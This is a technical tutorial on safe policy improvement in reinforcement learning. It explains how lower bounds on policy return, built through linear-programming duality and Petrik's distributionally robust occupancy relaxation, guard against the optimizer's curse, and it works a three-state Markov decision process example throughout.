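# Safe policy improvement through lower bounds on policy return in reinforcement learning

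## What the guarantee says and the concepts behind it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible. It produces a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Often a policy is already in use, such as a hospital's treatment protocol or a retailer's method of restocking its shelves. Researchers call this the baseline policy. Its owner would like a better one, but a bad one costs money or does harm, so the owner cannot try out candidates freely and has to judge them from past records or an imperfect simulator.

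Safe policy improvement is the task of producing, from such material, a new policy with a guarantee that it will do no worse than the baseline. Write ρ(π) for the return of a policy π, the total reward it earns on average, and π_B for the baseline. The usual requirement, as Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state it, is

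Pr( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_B) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is a tolerance and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. If ζ is above zero the new policy may be slightly worse than the old one, so "improvement" is a generous word. "Safe" is a narrow one. It concerns reward only, and Galesloot and colleagues separate it from the guarantee that a policy will keep out of forbidden states, for which they use a different device, a shield that removes risky actions from the menu.

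One way to get the guarantee is to compute a lower bound on the true return of every candidate policy, then choose the policy with the highest bound. The argument that this works is short, but it needs some definitions first.

### Returns, value functions and occupancy frequencies

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, a reward for every state and action, and a distribution α over starting states. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, and a randomised policy gives each action a probability. Fixing a policy π takes the choices away and leaves an ordinary random process, with a matrix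 P_π of transition probabilities and a vector r_π of expected rewards, one entry per state. Its return is

ρ(π) = α·(r_π + γP_π r_π + γ²P_π² r_π + …).

A process with three states illustrates these ideas. Let γ = 0.9, and let the process always start in s0. There, action a gives a reward of 0 and leads to s1, while action b gives a reward of 1 and leads to s2. Once in s1, the process stays there forever and gives a reward of 10 at every step. In s2, action c gives a reward of 0 and leads to s1, while action d gives a reward of 1 and keeps the process in s2.

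There are four deterministic policies, one for each pair of choices. A reward of 10 per step forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so (a, c) and (a, d) both return 0.9 × 100 = 90. They differ only in s2, which neither reaches. Policy (b, c) receives a reward of 1 first and reaches s1 one step later than the policies that choose a, so it returns 1 + 0.81 × 100 = 82. Policy (b, d) receives 1 per step forever and returns 10. Choosing b therefore gives a lower return than choosing a, even though its reward at the first step is higher.

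The value function v_π lists the return of π from each possible starting state. For (b, c) it is 82 in s0, 100 in s1 and 90 in s2. The value of a state equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next:

v_π = r_π + γP_π v_π.

The right-hand side is defined for any function v, not only for v_π. The Bellman operator of the policy, written L_π, maps v to r_π + γP_π v. (A second version, L, takes the best action in each state instead of the policy's own.) L_π is monotone, meaning that if v is nowhere above w, then L_π v is nowhere above L_π w. It is also a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the largest difference between two functions by at least the factor γ. Cevher (2025) states both properties for L in *Lecture 3* of a course on reinforcement learning, and they also hold for L_π. Any starting function therefore converges to v_π when L_π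 is applied repeatedly.

Occupancy frequencies describe the same process from the other side. Instead of asking what each state is worth, they record how much time the policy spends there:

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(the process is in s at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to 1. *Approximate Dynamic Programming By Minimizing Distributionally Robust Bounds* (Petrik, 2012) interprets γ as the probability that the process continues after each step, so d_π(s) is the probability that it ends in s. Under (b, c), the process ends in s0 with probability 0.1. It continues for one step and then ends in s2 with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. It ends in s1 with the remaining probability, 0.81.

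| Policy | Share of time in s0 | in s1 | in s2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 90 |
| (a, d) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 90 |
| (b, c) | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 82 |
| (b, d) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 |

Values and occupancies yield the same return by two routes:

ρ(π) = α·v_π = d_π·r_π/(1 − γ).

The first equality averages the values of the starting states. The second comes from writing the return as a sum over time steps of discounted expected reward and grouping the terms by state. The total discounted weight on state s is d_π(s)/(1 − γ), which multiplies r_π(s). For (b, c) the occupancies give (0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 + 0.09 × 0)/0.1 = 8.2/0.1 = 82, as before. Some writers leave out the division by 1 − γ. Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, define the value of a policy as an average reward per step, which here would be 8.2.

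### Why the highest estimate disappoints

Suppose now that the true returns are unknown and each policy has an estimate ρ̂(π) instead. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the policy with the highest estimate will, on average, have a true return below that estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and attributed it to selection, since an option ranks highest partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to be positive. In one of the paper's examples, three options are each worth exactly 0 and their independent estimates have a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces this example. Technion's lecture notes *Optimizer's Curse* (2020) give a more everyday one, the best grade out of n exams.

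There are usually far more than three options, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states (twenty states with two actions each already allow more than a million), and most of those policies are bad. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with a single state and 1,000 actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and was tried 10,000 times. Each of the other 999 actions gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and was tried once. About ten of those 999 will have received the reward by luck, so their observed average is perfect, while the first action will almost certainly have failed at least once. The action with the highest observed average is therefore nearly always a terrible one, even though there is plenty of data on the good one.

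Underestimates do much less damage, and Buckman and colleagues make the asymmetry exact. Write ρ* for the return of the best policy and π̂ for the policy with the highest estimate. Then

ρ* − ρ(π̂) ≤ min over π of [ρ* − ρ̂(π)] + max over π of [ρ̂(π) − ρ(π)].

The proof adds and subtracts ρ̂(π̂) on the left. The first term is small if at least one good policy has an estimate that is not much below its true return. The second term is the largest overestimate among all policies, so one large overestimate is enough to make it large. In the three-state example, suppose every estimate is off by at most a few points except the one for (b, d), which is 95. Then (b, d) is chosen, and the loss is 80.

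Better models and cleaner procedures do not reliably remove the problem. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that report gains from data-driven policies. All but two had evaluated the new policy with a predictive model of outcomes. They then built a synthetic version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities, in which no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still reported employment gains of around 60%, while published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. An estimated gain of that size is therefore not evidence by itself of a real improvement. This does not mean the real gains are zero, and one of the groups concerned has since produced estimates that avoid the method.

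The common defence is sample splitting, which uses one half of the data to choose the policy and the other half to evaluate it. This removes the winner's curse caused by random noise. It does not help when the models fitted to each half err in the same direction, which happens if the model has the wrong form or if the fitting procedure pulls estimates towards zero where data are thin. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the related point that even when a model is highly accurate on its training data, optimisation will still favour decisions where the model errs. Accuracy on past decisions is a poor guide because the new policy is meant to make different ones.

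### From a lower bound to a guarantee

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. It shrinks each estimate towards a prior expectation, which removes the disappointment on average if the prior is sound. A lower bound aims at something stronger. Let ρ̃(π) be a computable number with ρ̃(π) ≤ ρ(π) for every policy π, and let π̄ be the policy that somebody ends up choosing. Then

ρ(π̄) ≥ ρ̃(π̄).

There is nothing to prove, since the inequality holds for every policy and π̄ is one of them. What matters is that the method of choosing plays no part. An unbiased estimate loses its unbiasedness the moment somebody selects on it, whereas a bound that holds for all policies at once survives any amount of searching, including a search that stops early or gets stuck at a mediocre policy. (Bounds computed from data hold only with high probability, and then the probability has to cover all the candidates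 together.)

If the baseline's return is known and the new policy's lower bound satisfies ρ̃(π̄) ≥ ρ(π_B), then ρ(π̄) ≥ ρ̃(π̄) ≥ ρ(π_B), and the new policy is a safe improvement. If the baseline's return is uncertain, an upper bound on it can be used instead. The acceptance test is therefore to adopt the new policy if its lower bound is at least the baseline's return, or the upper bound on that return, and otherwise keep the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) analyses a test of this kind. Its output is safe either way, because keeping the baseline leaves the return unchanged.

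The test can be far too strict. Petrik and colleagues construct a case with one well-understood state and one state whose transitions are uncertain, in which the optimal policy and the baseline act the same way in the uncertain state. The optimal policy returns 11 and the baseline 10 if the uncertain transitions turn out well, and −9 and −10 if they turn out badly. Although the optimal policy is better by 1 in both cases, the test rejects it because it compares the optimal policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, 10. The test would reject even the baseline compared with itself, since its worst case is also below its best.

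There remains the question of how good the chosen policy is. Safety alone is cheap. In the three-state example no reward is negative, so ρ̃(π) = 0 is a valid lower bound for every policy, and a useless one. The relevant measure is the policy loss, the return of the best policy minus the return of the chosen one. Let π* be an optimal policy and let π̄ now be the policy with the highest bound among all policies. Then

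ρ* − ρ(π̄) ≤ ρ* − ρ̃(π̄) ≤ ρ* − ρ̃(π*).

The first step uses the bound at π̄. The second holds because π̄ has the highest bound of all policies, including π*. This chain appears in a proof by Petrik. The approach is attractive mainly because the looseness of the bound affects the guarantee only at the optimal policy, so the bound can be far too low for every other policy without weakening the guarantee. Buckman and colleagues' inequality gives the same result, because a lower bound never overestimates the return, so the term with the largest overestimate is never positive and drops out.

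In an invented example, a method assigns the bounds 70 to (a, c), 5 to (a, d), 75 to (b, c) and −40 to (b, d). It chooses (b, c), which is guaranteed a return of at least 75 and has a true return of 82. The loss is 8, within the limit of 90 − 70 = 20. The bound for (a, d) is too low by 85, but this does no harm. If the baseline is (b, d), with a known return of 10, the new policy passes the test easily. If the baseline is (b, c), with a known return of 82, no policy passes, and the baseline's owner misses the gain of 8 that (a, c) would have brought.

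The guaranteed return of a policy π̄ is ρ̃(π̄), which can be computed and compared with the baseline. The limit on policy loss depends on ρ* and ρ̃(π*), which nobody knows in advance, so it is useful for judging a method but not for certifying a particular policy. It also holds only if the search found the highest bound over a set of policies that includes an optimal one. If the set includes no optimal policy, the loss is at most ρ* minus the highest bound in that set.

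### Evaluating one policy by linear programming

Where could such a number come from? The exact return of a policy is the solution of a linear program, that is, of a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and linear programs have a structure that produces bounds almost for free. For a fixed policy π the program is:

maximise α·v subject to v ≤ r_π + γP_π v in every state.

A function v that meets the constraint is a subsolution. By monotonicity, v ≤ L_π v implies L_π v ≤ L_π(L_π v), and so on up a ladder that converges to v_π. Every subsolution therefore lies at or below v_π in every state, and α·v is a lower bound on the return. Since v_π is itself a subsolution, the maximum is exactly ρ(π). For (b, c) the three constraints are

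v(s0) ≤ 1 + 0.9·v(s2), v(s1) ≤ 10 + 0.9·v(s1), v(s2) ≤ 0.9·v(s1).

The second caps v(s1) at 100, so the third caps v(s2) at 90 and the first caps v(s0) at 82.

Solving v = r_π + γP_π v directly is a simpler way to compute 82. The inequality form is useful when the exact solution can't be computed. For example, v(s1) = 50, v(s2) = 45 and v(s0) = 41.5 satisfy all three constraints, so 41.5 is a valid but weak lower bound.

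The lower bound depends on the direction of the inequality. Nachum and Dai write the evaluation program as a minimisation with ≥ constraints, which has the same exact solution but yields upper bounds when the solution is only approximate. The better-known program for finding an optimal policy, which Cevher derives, also minimises, and requires v to be at least r + γPv for every action. Its feasible functions are all upper bounds on the optimal value function, so they limit the return any policy could achieve but guarantee no minimum return for a particular policy.

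Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the dual variables turn out to be occupancy frequencies:

minimise d·r_π/(1 − γ) subject to d ≥ 0 and (I − γP_πᵀ)d = (1 − γ)α.

The equations, called the flow equations, require the time spent in a state to equal the share that starts there plus the discounted share that flows in. Nachum and Dai describe this as conservation of probability mass. For (b, c), the equations are d(s0) = 0.1, d(s2) = 0.9·d(s0) and d(s1) = 0.9·d(s1) + 0.9·d(s2). Their solution is the 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81 found earlier.

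Weak duality is the fact that any v allowed in the first program gives a number no higher than any d allowed in the second. To see it, multiply the constraint on v in each state by d(s), which is not negative, and add up over the states. The result is d·(I − γP_π)v ≤ d·r_π. The flow equations turn the left side into (1 − γ)α·v, and division by 1 − γ gives

α·v ≤ d·r_π/(1 − γ).

Strong duality means that the best v and the best d give the same objective value, ρ(π).

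Complementary slackness describes when they meet. Call the amount by which v(s) falls short of r_π(s) + γ(P_π v)(s) the slack in state s. The same computation, with d_π for d, shows that the shortfall of the bound is the slack weighted by occupancy:

ρ(π) − α·v = d_π·(slack)/(1 − γ).

The weak bound of 41.5 for (b, c) has a slack of 10 + 45 − 50 = 5 in s1 and none elsewhere. This slack accounts for the entire gap of 0.81 × 5/0.1 = 40.5 between the bound and the true return of 82. So a bound equals the true return only if there is no slack in any state that the policy visits. Slack in other states does not lower the bound. For example, setting v(s2) to −1,000 still gives a bound of 90 for (a, c), because that policy never enters s2.

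The dual has as many flow equations as states, and, as Nachum and Dai point out for their version, the equations alone determine d. Since d_π is the only candidate, maximising would give the same value as minimising. Dropping or merging some of the equations, which is necessary when there are too many states to list, allows more vectors d. The minimum can then fall but cannot rise, so it remains a lower bound on ρ(π). Distributionally robust approximate dynamic programming (DRADP), the method of Petrik's 2012 paper, builds its bound on this relaxation.

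## How the lower bound on return is built

The flow equations balance the time that a policy spends in each state, with one equation per state. A warehouse with ten products and a hundred possible stock levels for each has 10²⁰ states, which is too many equations to write down. DRADP instead keeps a small number of weighted sums of the equations, with weights given by features. A feature assigns a number to every state, such as the total stock, or an indicator that equals 1 in some states and 0 in all others. Let Φ be the matrix with one row per state and one column per feature. A function v on the states is representable if it is a weighted sum of the features, so that v = Φx for some vector of weights x.

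### Which occupancies remain admissible

Take a deterministic policy π. For each feature φ, Petrik multiplies the flow equation of every state s by φ(s) and adds up the results. The non-negative vectors d that satisfy the summed equations form the set

D̃(π) = { d ≥ 0 : Φᵀ(I − γP_πᵀ)d = (1 − γ)Φᵀα }.

Call its members admissible. An indicator of a single state keeps that state's equation as it was. An indicator of a group of states keeps only the balance of the group as a whole, however the time divides among its members. In terms of functions, a non-negative d is admissible exactly when

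d·(v − γP_πv) = (1 − γ)α·v for every representable v.

The true occupancy d_π satisfies every flow equation, so it satisfies every weighted sum of them and belongs to D̃(π) whatever the features are. So, usually, do many other vectors, including some that no behaviour of the process could produce. The bound is the lowest return in the set:

ρ̃(π) = min over d ∈ D̃(π) of d·r_π/(1 − γ).

The minimum cannot exceed ρ(π), because d_π is one of the candidates and gives ρ(π). Adding a feature adds an equation, which can only remove candidates, so the bound rises or stays the same. With as many independent features as states, the candidates must satisfy all the flow equations, and the bound equals ρ(π).

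The term "distributionally robust" in the method's name comes from robust optimisation, which assumes only that a quantity lies in some set and plans for the worst member of that set. Usually the quantity really is uncertain, but here the transition probabilities may be known perfectly. Petrik deliberately treats the occupancy as uncertain because a set defined by few equations is easier to handle than a single vector with an enormous number of entries.

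Petrik's own definition also covers randomised policies. It uses d(s, a), the share of time spent taking action a in state s, and adds the cap d(s, a) ≤ π(s, a). For a deterministic policy, the cap is 0 for every unused action, so the definition reduces to the set above. For a randomised policy, the true frequency is d_π(s) times π(s, a), which makes the cap loose. The bound can therefore be below the true return even with every flow equation in place. Requiring the exact proportion when also searching for the policy would mean multiplying two unknowns, the state frequency and the policy.

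### Why one feature must be constant

Petrik assumes throughout that the constant function 1 is representable. The equation it contributes is the plain sum of all the flow equations. Each row of P_π sums to 1, so the discounted flow into all states together is γ times the total of d, and the sum reads

(1 − γ)·Σ_s d(s) = 1 − γ.

The entries of every admissible d therefore sum to 1. Without this equation the bound would still be valid, since a larger set has a lower minimum, but it could be worthless. Suppose that the only feature is the indicator of s1 in the three-state example, that the policy is (a, d), and that action d costs 1 per step where it used to earn 1. The one equation left does not mention s2. Time in s2 can then grow without limit, and the lowest return is minus infinity. (The cap in Petrik's definition stops each entry at 1, but the total can still be as large as the number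 of states.)

Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, where they train a predictor of rewards and transitions through the linear program for an optimal policy. To smooth the training, they replace the program's flow equations with a smaller number of random mixtures of them. This enlarges the feasible set, and the objective may then increase without limit. To prevent this, they keep the sum of all the flow equations as an extra constraint, which is the equation that a constant feature supplies.

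The total time in an admissible d is fixed at 1, so its return is a weighted average of rewards, divided by 1 − γ. The bound is therefore at least the lowest reward under the policy divided by 1 − γ. If the constant is the only feature, the bound equals this value.

### The example from the side of the occupancies

In the three-state example, actions a and c lead to s1 and earn nothing, actions b and d lead to s2 and earn 1, and each step in s1 earns 10. With only the constant feature, all the time can be spent in the state with the lowest reward. That reward is 0 for the policies (a, c), (a, d) and (b, c), and 1 for (b, d). Dividing by 0.1 gives a bound of 0 for the first three policies and 10 for (b, d).

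Adding the indicator of s1 restores the flow equation for s1. The process never starts in s1, so the time spent there must equal 0.9 times the time in all the states that lead to it.

- Under (a, c), every state leads to s1, so d(s1) = 0.9. The remaining 0.1 may lie in s0 or s2, but neither earns anything, and the return is 0.9 × 10/0.1 = 90 in any case.
- Under (a, d), the equation becomes d(s1) = 9·d(s0). Nothing prevents both from being zero. All the time then goes to s2, which earns 1 per step, and the bound is 10. The policy never visits s2, but the equation that would have ruled this out is missing.
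- Under (b, c), the equation becomes d(s1) = 9·d(s2). Both can again be zero, with all the time in s0, and the bound is 10. The true process leaves s0 after one step and never comes back.
- Under (b, d), only s1 leads to s1, so d(s1) = 0.9·d(s1), which forces it to 0. Both other states earn 1, and the bound is 10.

| Policy | True return | Bound with the constant only | Bound with the constant and the indicator of s1 |
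|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c) | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| (a, d) | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| (b, c) | 82 | 0 | 10 |
| (b, d) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The highest return in the same set is an upper bound. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) uses this bound for a fixed policy, with features of state-action pairs that again include the constant function. The paper proves that the bound is never below the true return, and that how far it can exceed the true return depends on how closely the features can represent the policy's value function. For (b, c) and the two features above, the highest admissible return is 90, with 0.9 of the time in s1 and 0.1 in s2. The two features therefore bound the return of (b, c) between 10 and 90.

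### Why a subset would not do

Earlier work instead restricted approximate occupancies to a smaller family. *Stable Dual Dynamic Programming* (Wang, Bowling and colleagues, 2007) replaced value functions with explicit distributions over states and used function approximation to scale up the approach. In a related manuscript, *Stable Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning with Dual Representations*, the approximate occupancies are mixtures of a few fixed basis distributions, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Such a mixture is always a probability distribution, so repeated updates cannot grow without bound, as updates of approximate value functions sometimes do. The manuscript also limits the size of the error to 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the best approximation in the family, but this limit does not determine the error's direction.

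Such an estimate can be too high or too low, sometimes by a lot. As an invented example, suppose the family consists of all mixtures of two distributions, one with all its time in s1 and the other with its time split equally between s0 and s2. For (b, d), no mixture satisfies all three flow equations. The mixture with the smallest sum of squared errors in those equations puts six sevenths of its time in s1 and gives a return of about 87, while the true return is 10. For (a, d), the same procedure gives about 82, while the true return is 90. An owner whose baseline has a return of 82 would accept (b, d) based on its estimate and end up with a return 72 lower.

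The difficulty arises when a vector in the small family satisfies the flow equations of the decision process only approximately. A vector that satisfies all of them is the true occupancy of the policy that chooses each action in proportion to its share of the time spent in the state, and the return computed from that vector is exact. In a large problem, however, nobody can check every equation, and the family may contain no such vector. *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019) also restricts occupancies to a low-dimensional subspace, and its stated aim is accordingly to find a policy that does well compared with a limited class of policies.

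Some methods combine both approximations. Dolgov and Durfee (2006), in *Symmetric Approximate Linear Programming for Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained Problems*, studied problems whose states are combinations of several variables. They found that a linear approximation of the occupancies alone requires computations that can't be done efficiently, so they approximated value functions and occupancies together. Restricting the value functions drops flow equations and enlarges the set of occupancies, whereas restricting the occupancies shrinks it. These effects change the computed return in opposite directions, and the construction doesn't determine which effect is larger. Petrik's superset sacrifices accuracy so that the sign of the error is known.

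### The form with a penalty, and its proof

Petrik first writes the bound in a longer form, which involves a value function as well as an occupancy. Recall that L_πv = r_π + γP_πv. Then

ρ̃(π) = max over representable v of [ α·v − max over d ∈ D̃(π) of d·(v − L_πv)/(1 − γ) ].

The term α·v would be the return if v were the value function of π. In each state, v − L_πv is the amount by which v overestimates one step's reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The penalty is the average of these differences over the admissible occupancy that makes the average largest.

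The proof that ρ̃(π) ≤ ρ(π) begins with the true occupancy. The equation for the gap between a subsolution's α·v and the true return uses only the flow equations, so it holds for every function v, representable or not. Rearranged, it reads

α·v − d_π·(v − L_πv)/(1 − γ) = ρ(π).

With the correct occupancy, the penalty fully cancels the error in v, however large that error is. If v = 1,000 in every state, for example, the penalty for (b, c) is 918 and the difference is 82. The bound instead uses the occupancy in D̃(π) with the largest penalty. Since d_π is in D̃(π), that penalty is at least as large as the one for d_π, so the bracket is at most ρ(π). This holds for every v, including the v that maximizes the bracket.

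The argument still holds if we describe value functions with one feature matrix, Φ_v, and choose the flow equations for the occupancies with another, Φ_d. Petrik shows that using different matrices has no benefit. If the two matrices are the same, every admissible d satisfies d·(v − γP_πv) = (1 − γ)α·v for every representable v. Then v cancels from the bracket, leaving d·r_π/(1 − γ), and the long formula reduces to the short one, the lowest admissible return.

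If the matrices differ, rewrite the bracket for a given d as

d·r_π/(1 − γ) + [ (1 − γ)α·v − d·(v − γP_πv) ]/(1 − γ).

Linear-programming duality allows the maximum over v and the minimum over d to be swapped, so that v can be chosen after d. The second term measures how far d violates the flow equations that Φ_v can express. If this term is non-zero for some representable v, multiplying v by a large number of the right sign makes the whole expression arbitrarily large, so such a d cannot attain the minimum. The minimizing d must therefore satisfy the equations from both Φ_v and Φ_d, and the bound is the same as it would be with the combined features in both roles.

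Policy (a, c) is a numerical example of this. Suppose the value functions use the constant and the indicator of s1, while the occupancies use only the constant. The function with values 90, 100 and 90 in s0, s1 and s2 is then representable and satisfies v = L_πv, so the penalty is 0 and the bound is 90. If the roles are exchanged, every constant v drops out of the bracket, and the bound is the lowest admissible return under both flow equations, which is again 90. From here on, a single matrix Φ is enough.

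### The same bound as a search over value functions

The short formula is a linear program with one unknown per state and one equation per feature. Its dual has one unknown per feature and one inequality per state. The weak-duality argument for the full program carries over, because an admissible d satisfies the flow equations as far as a representable v can express them. For a representable subsolution v, α·v is therefore no higher than the return of any admissible d. Strong duality then guarantees that the best v reaches the lowest such return, so for a deterministic policy

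ρ̃(π) = max { α·v : v representable and v ≤ r_π + γP_πv in every state }.

This is the evaluation program for a single policy, except that v must be a weighted sum of the features. Enlarging the set of occupancies is therefore the same approximation as restricting the set of value functions. It can lower the computed number but not raise it, because minimizing over more occupancies, or equivalently maximizing over fewer value functions, cannot give a higher result.

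The example comes out the same from this side. With the constant feature alone, v has a single value x in all three states, and the inequality in state s reads x ≤ r_π(s) + 0.9x, or x ≤ 10·r_π(s). The state with the lowest reward decides, which gives 0, 0, 0 and 10 once more. With the indicator of s1 added, v has one value w in s1 and a common value x in s0 and s2. The process starts in s0, so the task is to make x as large as possible. The inequality in s1 is w ≤ 10 + 0.9w for every policy and allows w = 100. The others depend on the policy:

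- (a, c): x ≤ 0.9w in both s0 and s2, so x = 90.
- (a, d): x ≤ 0.9w in s0, but x ≤ 1 + 0.9x in s2, so x = 10.
- (b, c): x ≤ 1 + 0.9x in s0 and x ≤ 0.9w in s2, so x = 10.
- (b, d): x ≤ 1 + 0.9x in both, so x = 10.

The failure for (a, d) occurs because the true values of s0 and s2 are 90 and 10 and the features do not distinguish the two states, so the lower value limits both. The case of (b, c) is less obvious, because its true values in s0 and s2 are close together, at 82 and 90. The function with values 82, 100 and 82 is representable and nowhere above the true value function, but it is not a subsolution, since in s0 it would need 82 ≤ 1 + 0.9 × 82 = 74.8. A step from s0 to s2 earns 1 and leads to a state that must be assigned the same value, and no common value above 10 satisfies the inequality. A representable function that lies below v_π must therefore also satisfy the inequality in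 every state separately.

The constant feature can also repair functions that fail the test. Subtracting a number k from v in every state lowers v by k but lowers r_π + γP_πv by only γk, so each inequality gains (1 − γ)k of room. If the worst violation is ε, lowering v by ε/(1 − γ) turns it into a subsolution. Petrik's general dual, which also covers randomised policies, permits violations but penalises each one by its size times π(s, a)/(1 − γ). A deterministic policy never needs to incur these penalties, because the repair lowers v by only the largest violation divided by 1 − γ, while the penalties add up over all violations.

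A subsolution is also easy to check, whatever program produced it, because anyone who knows the rewards and transitions can verify the inequality one state at a time. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) use this principle to build certificates for model checkers, programs that compute guaranteed properties of Markov decision processes. They want to guard against errors in the checkers, such as floating-point rounding and faults in commercial linear-program solvers. They proved the certificates sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and generated a verified program that checks them.

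Chatterjee and colleagues have a harder task in one respect, because theirs involves no discounting. If a state only loops back to itself, the true probability of reaching the target from it is 0, but its inequality is x ≤ x, which even x = 1 satisfies. They therefore add a second function that bounds the distance to the target. With a discount factor γ below 1, the inequality for such a state is v ≤ r + γv, which implies v ≤ r/(1 − γ), and the subsolution alone proves the bound.

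The proof requires every inequality. In a very large problem, an implementation can impose the inequalities for only a sample of states and actions, as Petrik's does, but the maximum may then exceed the true return. In the occupancy formulation, leaving out a state forces its d(s) to zero, which shrinks the set and can exclude d_π.

### Applying the acceptance test

Suppose the baseline is (b, c) and its owner knows from long use that it returns 82. With the constant feature alone, (b, d) has the highest bound, 10. Since 10 is less than 82, the owner keeps the baseline. Without this comparison, the owner would switch to (b, d), which is the worst of the four policies and returns 72 less than the baseline. With the indicator of s1 added, (a, c) has the highest bound, 90. Since 90 exceeds 82, the owner adopts (a, c) and increases the return by 8.

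The lower bound for the baseline, (b, c), is still only 10, but this does not matter because the owner knows the baseline's return. Even an owner who did not know it could safely adopt (a, c), because the highest admissible return of (b, c) is 90 and (a, c) returns at least 90.

The choice of features matters as much as their number. If the owner had instead combined the constant with an indicator of s2, the states s0 and s1 would share a value x. Action a earns nothing and leads from s0 to s1, so its inequality would be x ≤ 0.9x. The bounds would be 0 for both (a, c) and (a, d), about 5.3 for (b, c) and 10 for (b, d), and the owner would keep the baseline.

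## When the bound is tight and how much return it can give up

With the constant feature and the indicator of s1, the bound in the three-state example is tight, meaning exact, for (a, c) and (b, d), but it is 80 too low for (a, d), whose return equals that of (a, c). Petrik proves that the bound is tight if the policy is deterministic and the feature matrix is invertible. An invertible matrix requires as many independent features as states, so this condition covers only problems small enough to list every state, and in those the return can be computed directly. Complementary slackness gives a weaker condition that a few features can meet.

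### What exactness requires

For a deterministic policy π, the bound is the highest value of α·v among the representable subsolutions v. The linear program attains this maximum because the constant feature ensures that at least one representable subsolution exists and α·v cannot exceed the return ρ(π). Since α·v equals ρ(π) exactly when v = L_πv in every state that π visits, the bound is exact if and only if some representable subsolution meets this condition.

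A representable v_π is sufficient for the condition, because v_π satisfies the equation everywhere, but it is not necessary. When the constant is the only feature, the value function of (b, d) is not representable, since it is 10 in s0 and s2 and 100 in s1. But the constant function 10 satisfies the equation in s0 and s2, the only states that the policy visits, and satisfies the inequality in s1 with a slack of 9, so the bound of 10 is exact.

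A policy never leaves the set of states it visits, so the equations in those states force v to equal v_π there. In the other states, v only has to satisfy the inequality. How much freedom this leaves depends on the start distribution. If the process can start in any state, the policy visits every state, and the bound is exact only if v_π is representable.

Unvisited states can still lower the bound a lot. If the features are a constant and the indicator of s1, then s0 and s2 must have the same value, and the inequality for s2 alone lowers the bound for (a, d) from 90 to 10.

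Adding the equation d(s2) = 0 fixes this. The equation holds because no transition under (a, d) leads from s0 or s1 to s2. The remaining conditions are then d(s1) = 9·d(s0) and d(s0) + d(s1) = 1. Their only solution is d(s0) = 0.1 and d(s1) = 0.9, so the bound returns to 90. In terms of value functions, the added equation removes the inequality for s2, which is valid here because the policy never enters s2.

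Partial knowledge also tightens the bound. If the owner knew only that the policy spends at most a share m of its time in s2, the bound would be 90 − 80m, or 86 for m = 0.05. Any true linear statement about d_π can be added to the program as a constraint, and the bound remains valid because d_π is still among the candidates.

### Randomised policies

Even a full set of features does not make the bound exact for every randomised policy. Suppose a policy chooses a and b with equal probability in s0 and always chooses c in s2. The process never revisits s0, so the policy's return is 86, the average of 90 and 82, while the bound is 82.

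The gap comes from the cap d(s, a) ≤ π(s, a) in Petrik's definition. The flow equation for s0 fixes the total time there at 0.1, while the caps allow 0.5 for each action, so the minimisation can assign all of the 0.1 to b, the worse action. If the policy chose b with probability 0.05 instead, the cap would limit b to half the time in s0. The bound would then be 86, against a true return of 89.6.

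A cap on an action in a state takes effect only if the action's probability is smaller than the share of time spent in that state. In a problem with a million states, most of those shares are tiny, so the bound for a policy that mixes its actions can be close to the return of the worst policy that uses the same actions. Petrik claims exactness only for deterministic policies and notes in the proof that the argument does not extend further.

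The constraint that closes the gap is

d(s, a) = π(s, a)·Σ_a′ d(s, a′) for every state and action.

For a fixed policy, π(s, a) is a known number, so the constraint is linear. In the example it assigns 0.05 to each action in s0, and the bound becomes 86. Petrik and Subramanian (2014) use a program with the same effect in *RAAM*, a paper on merging similar states. Its unknowns are state frequencies, and it averages rewards and transitions over the policy's actions beforehand. They also point out that the program coincides with the capped version for deterministic policies.

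Using exact proportions instead of caps makes the problem harder to solve when the policy is also unknown. With the caps, π appears only in the dual program's objective, where it multiplies the penalties for violated inequalities, so the constraints on π stay separate from those on the value function. Petrik and Zilberstein (2011), in *Robust Approximate Bilinear Programming for Value Function Approximation*, call such a program a separable bilinear program and describe it as fairly easy to solve compared with the non-separable kind. With exact proportions, the dual constraint becomes v ≤ r_π + γP_πv, in which the unknown π multiplies the unknown v, so the program is no longer separable.

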